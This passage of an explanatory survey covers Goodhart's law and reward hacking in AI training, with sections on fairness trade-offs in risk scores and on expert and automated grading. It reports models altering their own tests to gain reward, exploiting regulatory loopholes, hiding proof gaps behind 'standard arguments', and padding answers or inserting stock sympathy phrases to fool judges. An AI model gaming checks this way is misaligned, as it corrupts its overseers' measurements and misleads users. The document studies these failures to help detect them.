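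Bouchard and colleagues measured a similar trade-off without any training. They removed the claims that a model's repeated answers supported least and had a model rewrite the answer from the rest. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing half the claims raised the share of true ones from 72% to about 90%. For an answer with 24 claims, that means losing about six true claims and six false ones, which leaves about 11 true and 1 false. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the edited answers sound more confident, because readers no longer see the claims the model was unsure about.

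## When does optimising a checkable surrogate pull a system away from the goal?

A model rewarded for factual precision can learn to leave out useful claims, and a model trained against a rubric can learn to pad its answers. Both are examples of **Goodhart's law**, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

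Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong, because developers have improved many models by optimising imperfect measures. The outcome depends on how the surrogate differs from the goal and on how hard the developer optimises. A developer can optimise by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-*n*), or by training the model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

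*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. The examples here are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example for a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The surrogate matches the goal only roughly, so the top scores are partly luck | The judge's marks vary at random, and the winning answer happened to get a generous one |
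| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Longer answers tend to be more complete, but nobody reads one of 40 pages |
| Causal | The surrogate goes with the goal but doesn't bring it about | Careful answers often cite the NHS, but adding a citation doesn't correct a wrong dose |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the surrogate | A company tunes its chatbot to the published rubric of a benchmark |

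### Noise

Suppose the true value of a chatbot's answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A judge's score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.5 units above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the share of such a gain that is real as the variance of the goal divided by the combined variance of the goal and the error. Here that share is one half, so the chosen answer is only about 1.8 units better than average, and the rest of its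 score comes from error.

Choosing with a perfect judge would have gained about 2.5 units, so choosing with the noisy one achieves about 70% of the possible gain. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the answer the noisy judge scores highest would be about 2.7 units better than average. Noise of this kind makes the chosen answer's score too high, but more optimisation still improves the answer.

That changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*². One error in 100 is then above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. If the developer keeps only answers that score above 3, they are on average about 0.8 units better than the model's average answer. With a threshold of 10 the advantage falls to about 0.2 units, and with a threshold of 100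 to 0.02. An answer that scores 100 almost certainly owes its score to a huge error, so the score is almost no evidence of its quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that optimising a surrogate pulls a system away from the goal whenever the surrogate's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal. They also examine a common safeguard, which penalises a model for its KL divergence, a number that grows as the model's probabilities depart from their original values. The penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one possible answer in a million mistakenly earns a million points. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains about 1,000 points on average, but its KL divergence stays small because it behaves as before 99.9% of the time.

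A cap on the reward rules this out. A proof either passes or fails, and a rubric score has a maximum, so no single error can be worth a million points. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models trained on human preferences and found their rewards mostly consistent with light tails. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the spread of the rewards rather than the errors. It is also limited, because both models were small.

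Light tails offer less protection when errors depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence they assume seems not to hold in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption. If the goal and the error are both normal, each extra unit of score brings

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

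units of the goal, where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance, which is negative if bad answers tend to get the most undeserved credit. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is the one half from before. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so choosing higher scores means choosing worse answers. A judge that reads vague answers generously could produce this pattern. It can't happen if the goal varies more than the error does, which is the case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse and call benign.

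El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Independent noise in the surrogate causes at worst the weak form. The strong form requires high scores to be connected with bad results, often because the surrogate leaves out part of the goal.

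### Omission

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. In the paper's model, a worker has limited attention, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. If the employer can measure one task well but can't measure the others, the best contract may be a fixed wage.

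To illustrate the effect, suppose a chatbot must divide a fixed amount of text between covering the medical points, which a rubric measures, and making the urgent advice easy to find, which the rubric doesn't measure. The answer's value is the sum of the square roots of the two shares, so the first sentences devoted to each quality help most.

| Share spent on medical points | Measured value | Total value |
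|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The measured value rises with every row of the table, while the total rises to 1.41 and then falls to 1. The last tenth of the space adds 0.05 to the measured quality and removes 0.32 from the unmeasured one. The example has no noise, and the checker makes no mistakes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a much more general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about several qualities that compete for a limited resource, and the surrogate includes only some of them. If raising any quality far enough takes more of the resource than the gain is worth, and an omitted quality can fall low enough, then optimising the surrogate eventually leaves people worse off than when they started, with no limit on the size of the loss. The loss in the table is limited only because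 the unmeasured quality can't fall below zero.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being. The same thing happens whichever two qualities they reward.

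Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that small improvements in an incomplete surrogate improve the total if the surrogate includes the qualities that matter most at the moment and the system doesn't waste resources. The developer has to change the surrogate as conditions change. Someone who starts at 10% in the table can reward medical coverage until it fills half the space, but must then start rewarding clarity. This works only if the developer notices in time, so the system must not change things faster than people can react.

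Economists' remedies partly carry over. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A developer could train a separate model to calculate doses, where a strict check covers most of what matters, and not use that reward to train the model that talks to parents. The developer could also not train on the surrogate at all, which is the equivalent of paying a fixed wage. This can work for a language model that already answers reasonably well, just as a fixed wage suits a teacher who would teach well without a bonus.

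### Adaptation

The calculations so far treat the errors as given, but training can turn a rare error into a common one.

Suppose a model's honest attempts at programming problems succeed 20% of the time, and in one attempt out of a thousand it instead uses a trick that always passes the tests. Assume each round of training multiplies the probability of each approach in proportion to its success rate. The trick succeeds five times as often, so its odds grow fivefold each round, and after five rounds the model uses it in about three quarters of its attempts. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the trick's odds would grow by only 11% a round, and it would take about 66 rounds before the model used it in half of its attempts. Real training is less regular, and honest attempts usually improve along the way, but the comparison suggests that the risk of training a model to use such tricks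 is greater on hard tasks.

An experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, supports this. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them alter the tests that determined the reward, but did not suggest it. Both models tried to alter the tests almost immediately, but did it badly and earned little reward. They then tried to solve the problems, most of which were too hard for them, and after about 25 training steps returned to altering the tests, this time successfully. This happened in all five runs of each model.

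When Wu and Tang used easier problems, one model kept solving them without cheating to the end, but the other, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. Limiting the number of correct solutions that counted in each update made both models return to cheating sooner. The same fault in a checker can therefore be nearly harmless on one set of tasks and lead to cheating that dominates training on another. Wu and Tang acknowledge that developers rarely let a model edit its own tests, so their results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it occurs.

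Closing each loophole as it appears may not stop a system from exploiting new ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with simulated regulations, each successful exploit led to a new rule banning it, and the model had to obey all the rules so far. Training then moved towards subtler loopholes, and the rules and exploits never settled.

### When is a surrogate hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a surrogate could ever make things worse. Let *J*₁(π) be the average value of a policy π according to the goal, and *J*₂(π) its average value according to the surrogate. The two are **hackable** if there are policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

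*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, the surrogate prefers one policy and the goal prefers the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner if clean. If the owner rewards only the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable, because a clean kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the rewarded rooms. In this house, leaving rooms out of the reward is safe as long as together they are worth no more than any single room included.

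This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else with one that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The surrogate scores the first robot higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that an unhackable surrogate must either rank all policies exactly as the goal does or give them all the same value, provided the set of policies contains an *open set*. This means roughly that every small adjustment to some policy's probabilities is also available. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the surrogate.

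The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also doesn't strictly cover large language models. They have far fewer parameters than there are texts they could be asked to continue, so they can't make every small adjustment independently. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of policies without an open set allow a useful unhackable surrogate.

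A useful unhackable surrogate exists for any finite set of policies, unless the policies' behaviour varies along a single line, for instance if they differ only in how often they turn left instead of right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception to the original theorem.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the idea from rewards to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly. For simulators, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee that exploitability can be avoided. Under a more relaxed definition, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without the problem arising. Like the simulation lemma, this result favours short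 tasks.

These theorems show that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts policies that score badly on the surrogate but would serve the goal very well, even if training is very unlikely to produce them. Their example is a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to a developer's concerns. It applies to a surrogate that correlates with the goal on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the untrained model. The surrogate is hackable if the policy that maximises it serves the goal worse than the reference policy does. This definition therefore tolerates a surrogate that sends training slightly off course, provided the resulting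 policy serves the goal at least as well as the reference policy.

### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues set out to measure how far a developer can optimise a surrogate before results on the actual goal get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against one of these, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

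They measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The change in the goal fitted two formulas:

- With best-of-*n*, the gain is *d*(*α* − *βd*).
- With reinforcement learning, it is *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

The number *α* describes how quickly performance on the goal improves at first, and *β* describes how strongly the surrogate's faults counteract that improvement. Under the best-of-*n* formula, performance on the goal peaks at distance *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

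For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows very slowly with *n*. If the peak were at *d* = 2, a developer would reach it by choosing from about 148 answers and lose the whole gain only by choosing from about 24 million. Training can move a model much further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that training took far more KL divergence to produce the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

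They derived the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the reward model more. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. The fall after the peak shows that noise wasn't the only problem, since performance on the goal would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and normal.

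These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and their "goal" was the output of another model. Later work has reproduced the general shape of the curve but not the exact formulas. The medical rubric training by Mahmoud and colleagues showed a similar rise and decline under the weak judge. Larger models exploited that judge about as much as the small one did, in line with Gao and colleagues' result.

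### How the four conversions hold up

All four conversions leave things out, but they differ in how reliable their checkers are and in how much evidence there is from heavy optimisation.

| Conversion | What it tends to omit | Checker error | Optimisation it has withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | Conditions and requirements nobody wrote down | Rare, though Lean's kernel has had faults | A great deal when people fix the statement, little when the model writes it |
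| Simulator | Parts of the real world, including real users | Low when a program reads the result, higher when a model judges it | Varies widely, depending on whether training reaches a fault |
| Rubric | Unlisted mistakes and how the parts of an answer fit together | Common with weak judges | A few hundred training steps with a weak judge, more with a strong one |
| List of claims | Missing information, emphasis and misleading order | Mistakes in splitting, evidence and verdicts | Largely untested as a reward for writing answers |

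Whether optimising against a formal statement pulls a system away from the goal depends mostly on who writes the statement. The models that attempted Adamczewski and Bloom's conjectures could search widely for proofs but couldn't change the questions, and the solutions that Bloom explained seem genuine. The models that Yan and colleagues trained wrote their own specifications, and they learned to write weak ones when they were rewarded only for passing the checker.

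Claim-by-claim checking has a built-in weakness, because the claims a model writes determine what the checker examines. Experiments have trained the models that split texts into claims, or filtered finished answers. Both optimise the score much less strongly than training a model to write answers that maximise it.

The length of training in a simulator is a poor predictor of whether a system will drift from the goal. OpenAI's robot hand could still turn a real block after very long training, whereas the hide-and-seek agents could find a fault in their simulator, and more training made them better at exploiting it. Rubrics leave out things that matter, and judges make mistakes when applying them, so a better judge removes only the mistakes in applying the rubric.

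### How developers can notice drift

Because the training reward can keep rising as answers get worse, developers need information that the surrogate doesn't supply.

**A measure kept out of training.** Wu and Tang separately tested their models' programming ability on three sets of problems where the models were not allowed to change the tests. A model that had only learned to cheat would do badly on these. The separate measure should have different faults from the reward, because if the same LLM judge supplies both, its mistakes will raise both. A measure also loses some of its independence once developers use it to choose between training runs. If its random error is as large as the real differences between the runs, half of the winner's lead is due to luck, as in the best-of-100 calculation.

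Experts who review a sample of answers can find faults that no automatic measure covers, but a small random sample easily misses rare ones. If 1% of answers exploit the checker, an expert has to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Sampling from the answers with the highest rewards is more efficient. If all the exploits are in the top 5% of answers, they make up a fifth of that group, and reading 14 answers from that group gives the same chance of seeing one, though the expert still has to recognise it.

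Review can also test the checker directly. Liu and colleagues used a model to decide whether a strategy exploited a known loophole, and had people label 100 of its decisions. Two annotators agreed on 83, and a third settled the rest. The model's verdict matched the final label in 93, so it agreed with that label more often than the first two annotators agreed with each other. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of matches and non-matches, so 93% isn't an estimate of the model's accuracy in ordinary use.

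To find what a rubric omits, developers can show people two answers, one from before training and one from after, and ask which they would rather receive. The people aren't shown the rubric or told which answer is which. Their judgements have their own biases, as Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison without the rubric showed, so a disagreement with the rubric is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove that the rubric is at fault.

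Wu and Tang also looked for signs of cheating in their models' internal activity. They used pairs of everyday sentences about taking or not taking shortcuts to extract a pattern of activity. A cheating attempt scored higher on this pattern than a non-cheating one about 97% of the time. They then used the pattern to reduce the reward for suspicious attempts. That made it part of the surrogate, so a developer who did the same would need some other measure to check whether the model had learned to cheat without showing the pattern.

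A fading correlation between surrogate and goal is a weak warning sign. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation among selected outputs shrinks towards zero even in the benign case. In the example with equal noise, answers that score above 10 are more than 5 units better than average, but the correlation between their scores and true values is only about 0.13, because the scores are so close together that the remaining differences are mostly noise. Developers learn more by comparing the average quality of the model's answers at different stages of training.

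### The case for using imperfect surrogates

Many researchers would object that all this makes surrogates sound more dangerous than they are. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in only five.

The theory supports this view when optimisation is limited. Choosing the best of 100 answers with a very noisy judge achieved 70% of the possible gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in a well-chosen incomplete surrogate help, and the curves measured by Gao and colleagues rise before they fall. Kwa and colleagues add that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences succeeds despite its faulty rewards. Something else, perhaps light-tailed errors, must have made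 those rewards more reliable than the worst-case results suggest.

This is a good argument for using surrogates, but "limited" has no fixed meaning. A few hundred training steps were too many when GPT-4o-mini did the medical grading, but not when a stronger judge did. The safe amount of optimisation also depends on the optimiser, so a surrogate that worked well with one system may not work with a better one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had used for years as a standard test. An improved training method eventually got the robot to cartwheel, which raised its score so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

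## Which parts of a judgement cannot be converted without settling a dispute, and how do mixed designs handle them?

The mismatch between surrogate and goal is obvious when a simulated runner turns cartwheels, but it is harder to recognise when the people who set the task disagree about what they want. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave art and democracy as examples of ideas whose proper meaning people dispute endlessly, with reasonable arguments on each side. Fairness is another, and a developer who writes a formal definition of it has to take a side.

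### A risk score that cannot be fair in every sense

Suppose a court uses a score to predict which defendants will reoffend within two years, and the score flags some of them as high risk. Its *precision* is the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. Its *detection rate* is the share of reoffenders it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. It seems reasonable to ask that each of these rates be the same for every group if the score is to be fair.

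In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates of reoffending, 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The score has 80% precision and an 80% detection rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged, at 80% precision | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged who don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
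| All people who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| **False-positive rate** | **20%** | **5%** |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B. The developer could raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging another 120 people who won't reoffend, but that would cut the group's precision from 80% to 50%.

Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *p* is the base rate, *v* the precision and *t* the detection rate, then

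false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

Suppose a share *p* of a group reoffends, a score flags a share *t* of those reoffenders, and a share *v* of all its flags are correct. The correct flags then cover a share *pt* of the group. There are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for each correct one, so the wrong flags cover *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v* of the group. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different base rates *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct or no reoffenders are flagged.

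Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for scores that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and people who don't reoffend should have the same average score, *x*, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, *p*, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). Two different base rates can give the same *x* and *y* only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so the score must predict perfectly. The researchers also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly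 equal.

These results explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally precise for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a rating reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. The recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and putting these into Chouldechova's formula gives almost exactly the false-positive rates that ProPublica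 reported.

The data also contain an earlier conversion, because they count recorded arrests as reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the base rates partly measure policing.

### Does a formula clarify the dispute or replace it?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues defend formal definitions in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) because an algorithm's designers have to specify what it predicts and from which data, so outsiders can examine those choices. Chouldechova's arithmetic applies equally to a human judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk, but a judge never has to state which error rate matters more, and may not know.

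Selbst, boyd and colleagues warn of a "formalism trap" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They argue that no mathematical definition can fully capture fairness, because it depends partly on procedure and context and stays open to challenge. Comparing error rates, for instance, doesn't address whether a defendant can contest the score, or whether a court should detain people for crimes they haven't committed.

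The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the proposed measures aren't requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people divided between two rooms, each carrying a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor that uses only each coin's true chance treats nobody unfairly, yet it can violate nearly all the measures, including equal false-positive rates, though not calibration. If Hedden is right, the conflict is less serious than it looks, but his example leaves out how people came to have different chances, which was much of what the COMPAS dispute was about.

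The formula clarifies which properties a score can't have at the same time. But if a developer then picks one measure for convenience and everyone calls the result fair, that choice replaces the question of what is fair. Mathematicians could give Erdős problem 741 a separate answer for each meaning of "density", but a court has to either detain or release a defendant, so somebody must choose which measure to use.

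### What First Proof's referees assess

An evaluator can convert part of a judgement and leave the rest to people. In mathematics, for example, First Proof gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, and experts read the answers. FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, accepts only questions that somebody has stated in Lean.

The first round had no formal grading. *Inquiry & Impact*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a process like a journal's for the second round. Four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 submissions, with one missing because of a technical fault. Thirty referees met for two days in June. Two or three of them read each submission, which carried a random animal name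 instead of the system's name. The editors then gave each submission one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

Much of the referees' work was finding errors that Lean would also have caught. One submission quoted a theorem equivalent to the problem, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's own author, and deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem. Other parts of the work have no obvious formal counterpart:

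- **Whether an answer is the kind of answer wanted.** Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain whole numbers, meaning a natural family of objects that each number counts. A purely formal version would accept the list 1, 2, …, *c* as a family of *c* objects. Three systems gave correct interpretations, and the referees compared how natural they were.
- **Whether a partial answer is enough.** Problem 3 asked for which probabilities an inequality holds, and even the human solution settled only part of the range. One system missed the central idea of that solution but proved the inequality for a different family of values, which the referees judged correct and new.
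- **Whether the work gives proper credit.** A correct solution to problem 2 followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it.

At least one system passed, meaning it received one of the top two verdicts, on seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this combines the successes of all four systems, so no single system scored 70%. The figure also depends on a disputed meaning of "solved". The editors ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof must receive a verdict of minor revisions or better, however bad its citations, although they thought a journal would probably have rejected the solution that copied its labels. If any citation fault the referees listed had meant failure, only three problems would have had a passing solution.

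In the third round, reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), so readers can decide how much each matters. First Proof (2026) reported in October that ProofCouncil, a system that calls several models repeatedly, answered nine of ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra seven. A solution could still count as correct if it had small errors that were easy to fix. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed.

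### The cost and weak points of expert review

If all thirty referees worked both days, the second round took about a day and a half of expert time per submission, not counting writing and checking the problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117 to generate. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which grades university-level proofs, also needed many expert hours, with 48 evaluators and more than 1,000 hours in total. Expert review like this is too slow to supply the rewards for a training run.

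Experts also disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic graders from First Proof's second round. It dropped one system's error-filled submissions and, of the roughly 30 that remained, kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Some disagreements were mild, as when one referee rated a solution to problem 1 "essentially flawless" and the other asked for clearer wording.

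Referees are easiest to mislead at the hardest step. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often explained routine steps at length and passed quickly over difficult ones, sometimes by citing "standard arguments" or papers that didn't contain the claimed result. One answer to problem 5 misquoted a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. First Proof only tests systems, but a model trained on referees' verdicts could learn to hide gaps this way.

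The third round used scores from −1 to 1 to discourage bluffing. If a correct proof earned 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, submitting would raise a system's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 50%. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and got three of the other five right.

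### Rewards that combine code, rubrics and an overall mark

For training, developers can divide the work among automatic graders. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, do this for writing, advice and instructions with exact constraints. Before training, one language model writes a weighted rubric for each request. Another finds any requirement that a program can test, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and writes the test. During training, each answer gets three scores between 0 and 1: *r* from an LLM judge applying the rubric, *c* for the share of tests passed, and *g* for the judge's overall impression. If the request has at least one testable constraint, the reward is

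(*r* + *c* + *αg*) / (2 + *α*)

where *α* sets the weight of the overall impression. That impression is there to catch what separate criteria miss, such as parts of an answer that don't fit together.

Under this formula, an answer that breaks a hard constraint can score higher than one that meets it. Suppose a parent asks for advice in at most 100 words, the word limit is the only test, and *α* is 1. A 300-word answer with *r* = 1 and *g* = 0.9 fails the test but scores 0.63, while a 90-word answer with *r* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.3 passes and scores 0.60.

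*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which concerns training models to write code, recommends a stricter rule, that the judge's score should also be zero if the program rejects an output. Otherwise the model learns to get partial credit for work that doesn't function. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) takes a middle course. It adds up the hard rules and gives the softer principles so little weight that, together, they seem unable to make up for one broken rule. In both of these stricter designs, a mistaken test does more harm, as it does when a rubric includes a veto.

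Weng and colleagues first tested their reward on sets of answers whose quality was already known. On RewardBench v2, a judge based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.0 alone and 85.1 with the mixed reward, while Skywork-RM-v2-8B, an ordinary trained reward model, scored 84.1. The judge improved more on precise instructions, where code should help most, rising from 61.8 to 71.0. On RM-Bench, the trained reward model scored 92.8 and the mixed reward 91.1. The mixed reward therefore clearly improves on the judge alone, but does not consistently beat a good trained reward model.

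Training four models with the mixed reward raised their average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Those gains are relative to the models before training, so they don't show that a single reward would have done worse. Weng and colleagues removed parts of the reward in separate tests and concluded that the rubric, the code and the overall mark each contribute.

Good evidence supports using code wherever it can settle a question. *OpenComputer* (2026) had people judge 120 attempts at desktop tasks. A program that read the applications' data matched the human verdicts on 113 of them, and an LLM judge that looked at screenshots matched on 95.

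Weng and colleagues' design needs no expert time because models write the rubrics and the tests, but this also means that no expert confirms that the rubrics reward the right things. An LLM judge gives two of the three scores, so a model can still exploit that judge's bias towards length or a confident tone. The researchers lower *α* steadily during training, which should limit exploitation of the overall mark but also weakens the only score that can penalise faults the rubric leaves out.

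An LLM judge is especially easy to fool if it believes an agent's report that a task succeeded. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes Sauron, in which one model collects evidence from the files and the record of the agent's actions, and a second checks each finding against its source. Sauron caught 97% of planted failures and wrongly flagged 2% of sound attempts. A model in training might find failures that nobody thought to plant.

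### Rubrics compiled into programs

Another approach removes the LLM judge from training altogether. *Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) describes JC-RL, in which a language model turns each rubric into a Python program that scores answers in milliseconds. On creative writing, a model trained this way scored 70.05, compared with 72.72 for one trained with an LLM judge, and training took less than half the time.

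The programs don't have to check every criterion. If an answer meets six criteria out of nine, and the program tests one chosen at random, the answer earns a point two times out of three. Over many draws, the average equals the score from checking all nine. In one experiment, training on a single random criterion reached the same level as training on all nine. This saves computation, but any fault in the rubric remains.

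Chauhan calls the programs "non-hackable", which is too strong. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, but the criterion "shows empathy" has to be converted into something code can detect, perhaps phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". A model could then earn the point by opening every answer with such a phrase. An LLM judge might notice that the sympathy was out of place, which a phrase search cannot do. Chauhan acknowledges that the method's developers didn't test whether qualities like empathy survive the conversion, and that nobody has tried the method on medical or legal advice. The method needs no expert time for each answer, but an expert checking the conversion would have to read the code as well as the rubric.

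### Ranking answers without defining quality

People can often say which of two jokes is funnier without being able to explain why. *Tournament Style RL* uses such comparisons for training. Developers collect a small set of reference answers, from poor to excellent, and rank them. An automatic judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. An answer that beats six of eight references earns 0.75. The references never change, so scores from different stages of training remain comparable. With eight references, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only an eighth.

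The researchers report that their method did better than existing ones on four subjective tasks, with two models. People who compared the outputs without knowing which method produced them also preferred those from the researchers' method.

This method needs no written criteria, so it can take very little expert time. A developer who wants expert taste to guide the reward needs experts only to choose and rank the references. The judge can still be gamed. If it prefers longer answers, that bias would affect every comparison, so a padded answer could win them all. Also, once an answer beats every reference, improving it further can't raise its reward.

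Ranking doesn't settle disputes about quality either. Suppose three readers rank three stories. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each story wins one of its two comparisons, so all three score 0.5, although no reader thinks they are equally good.
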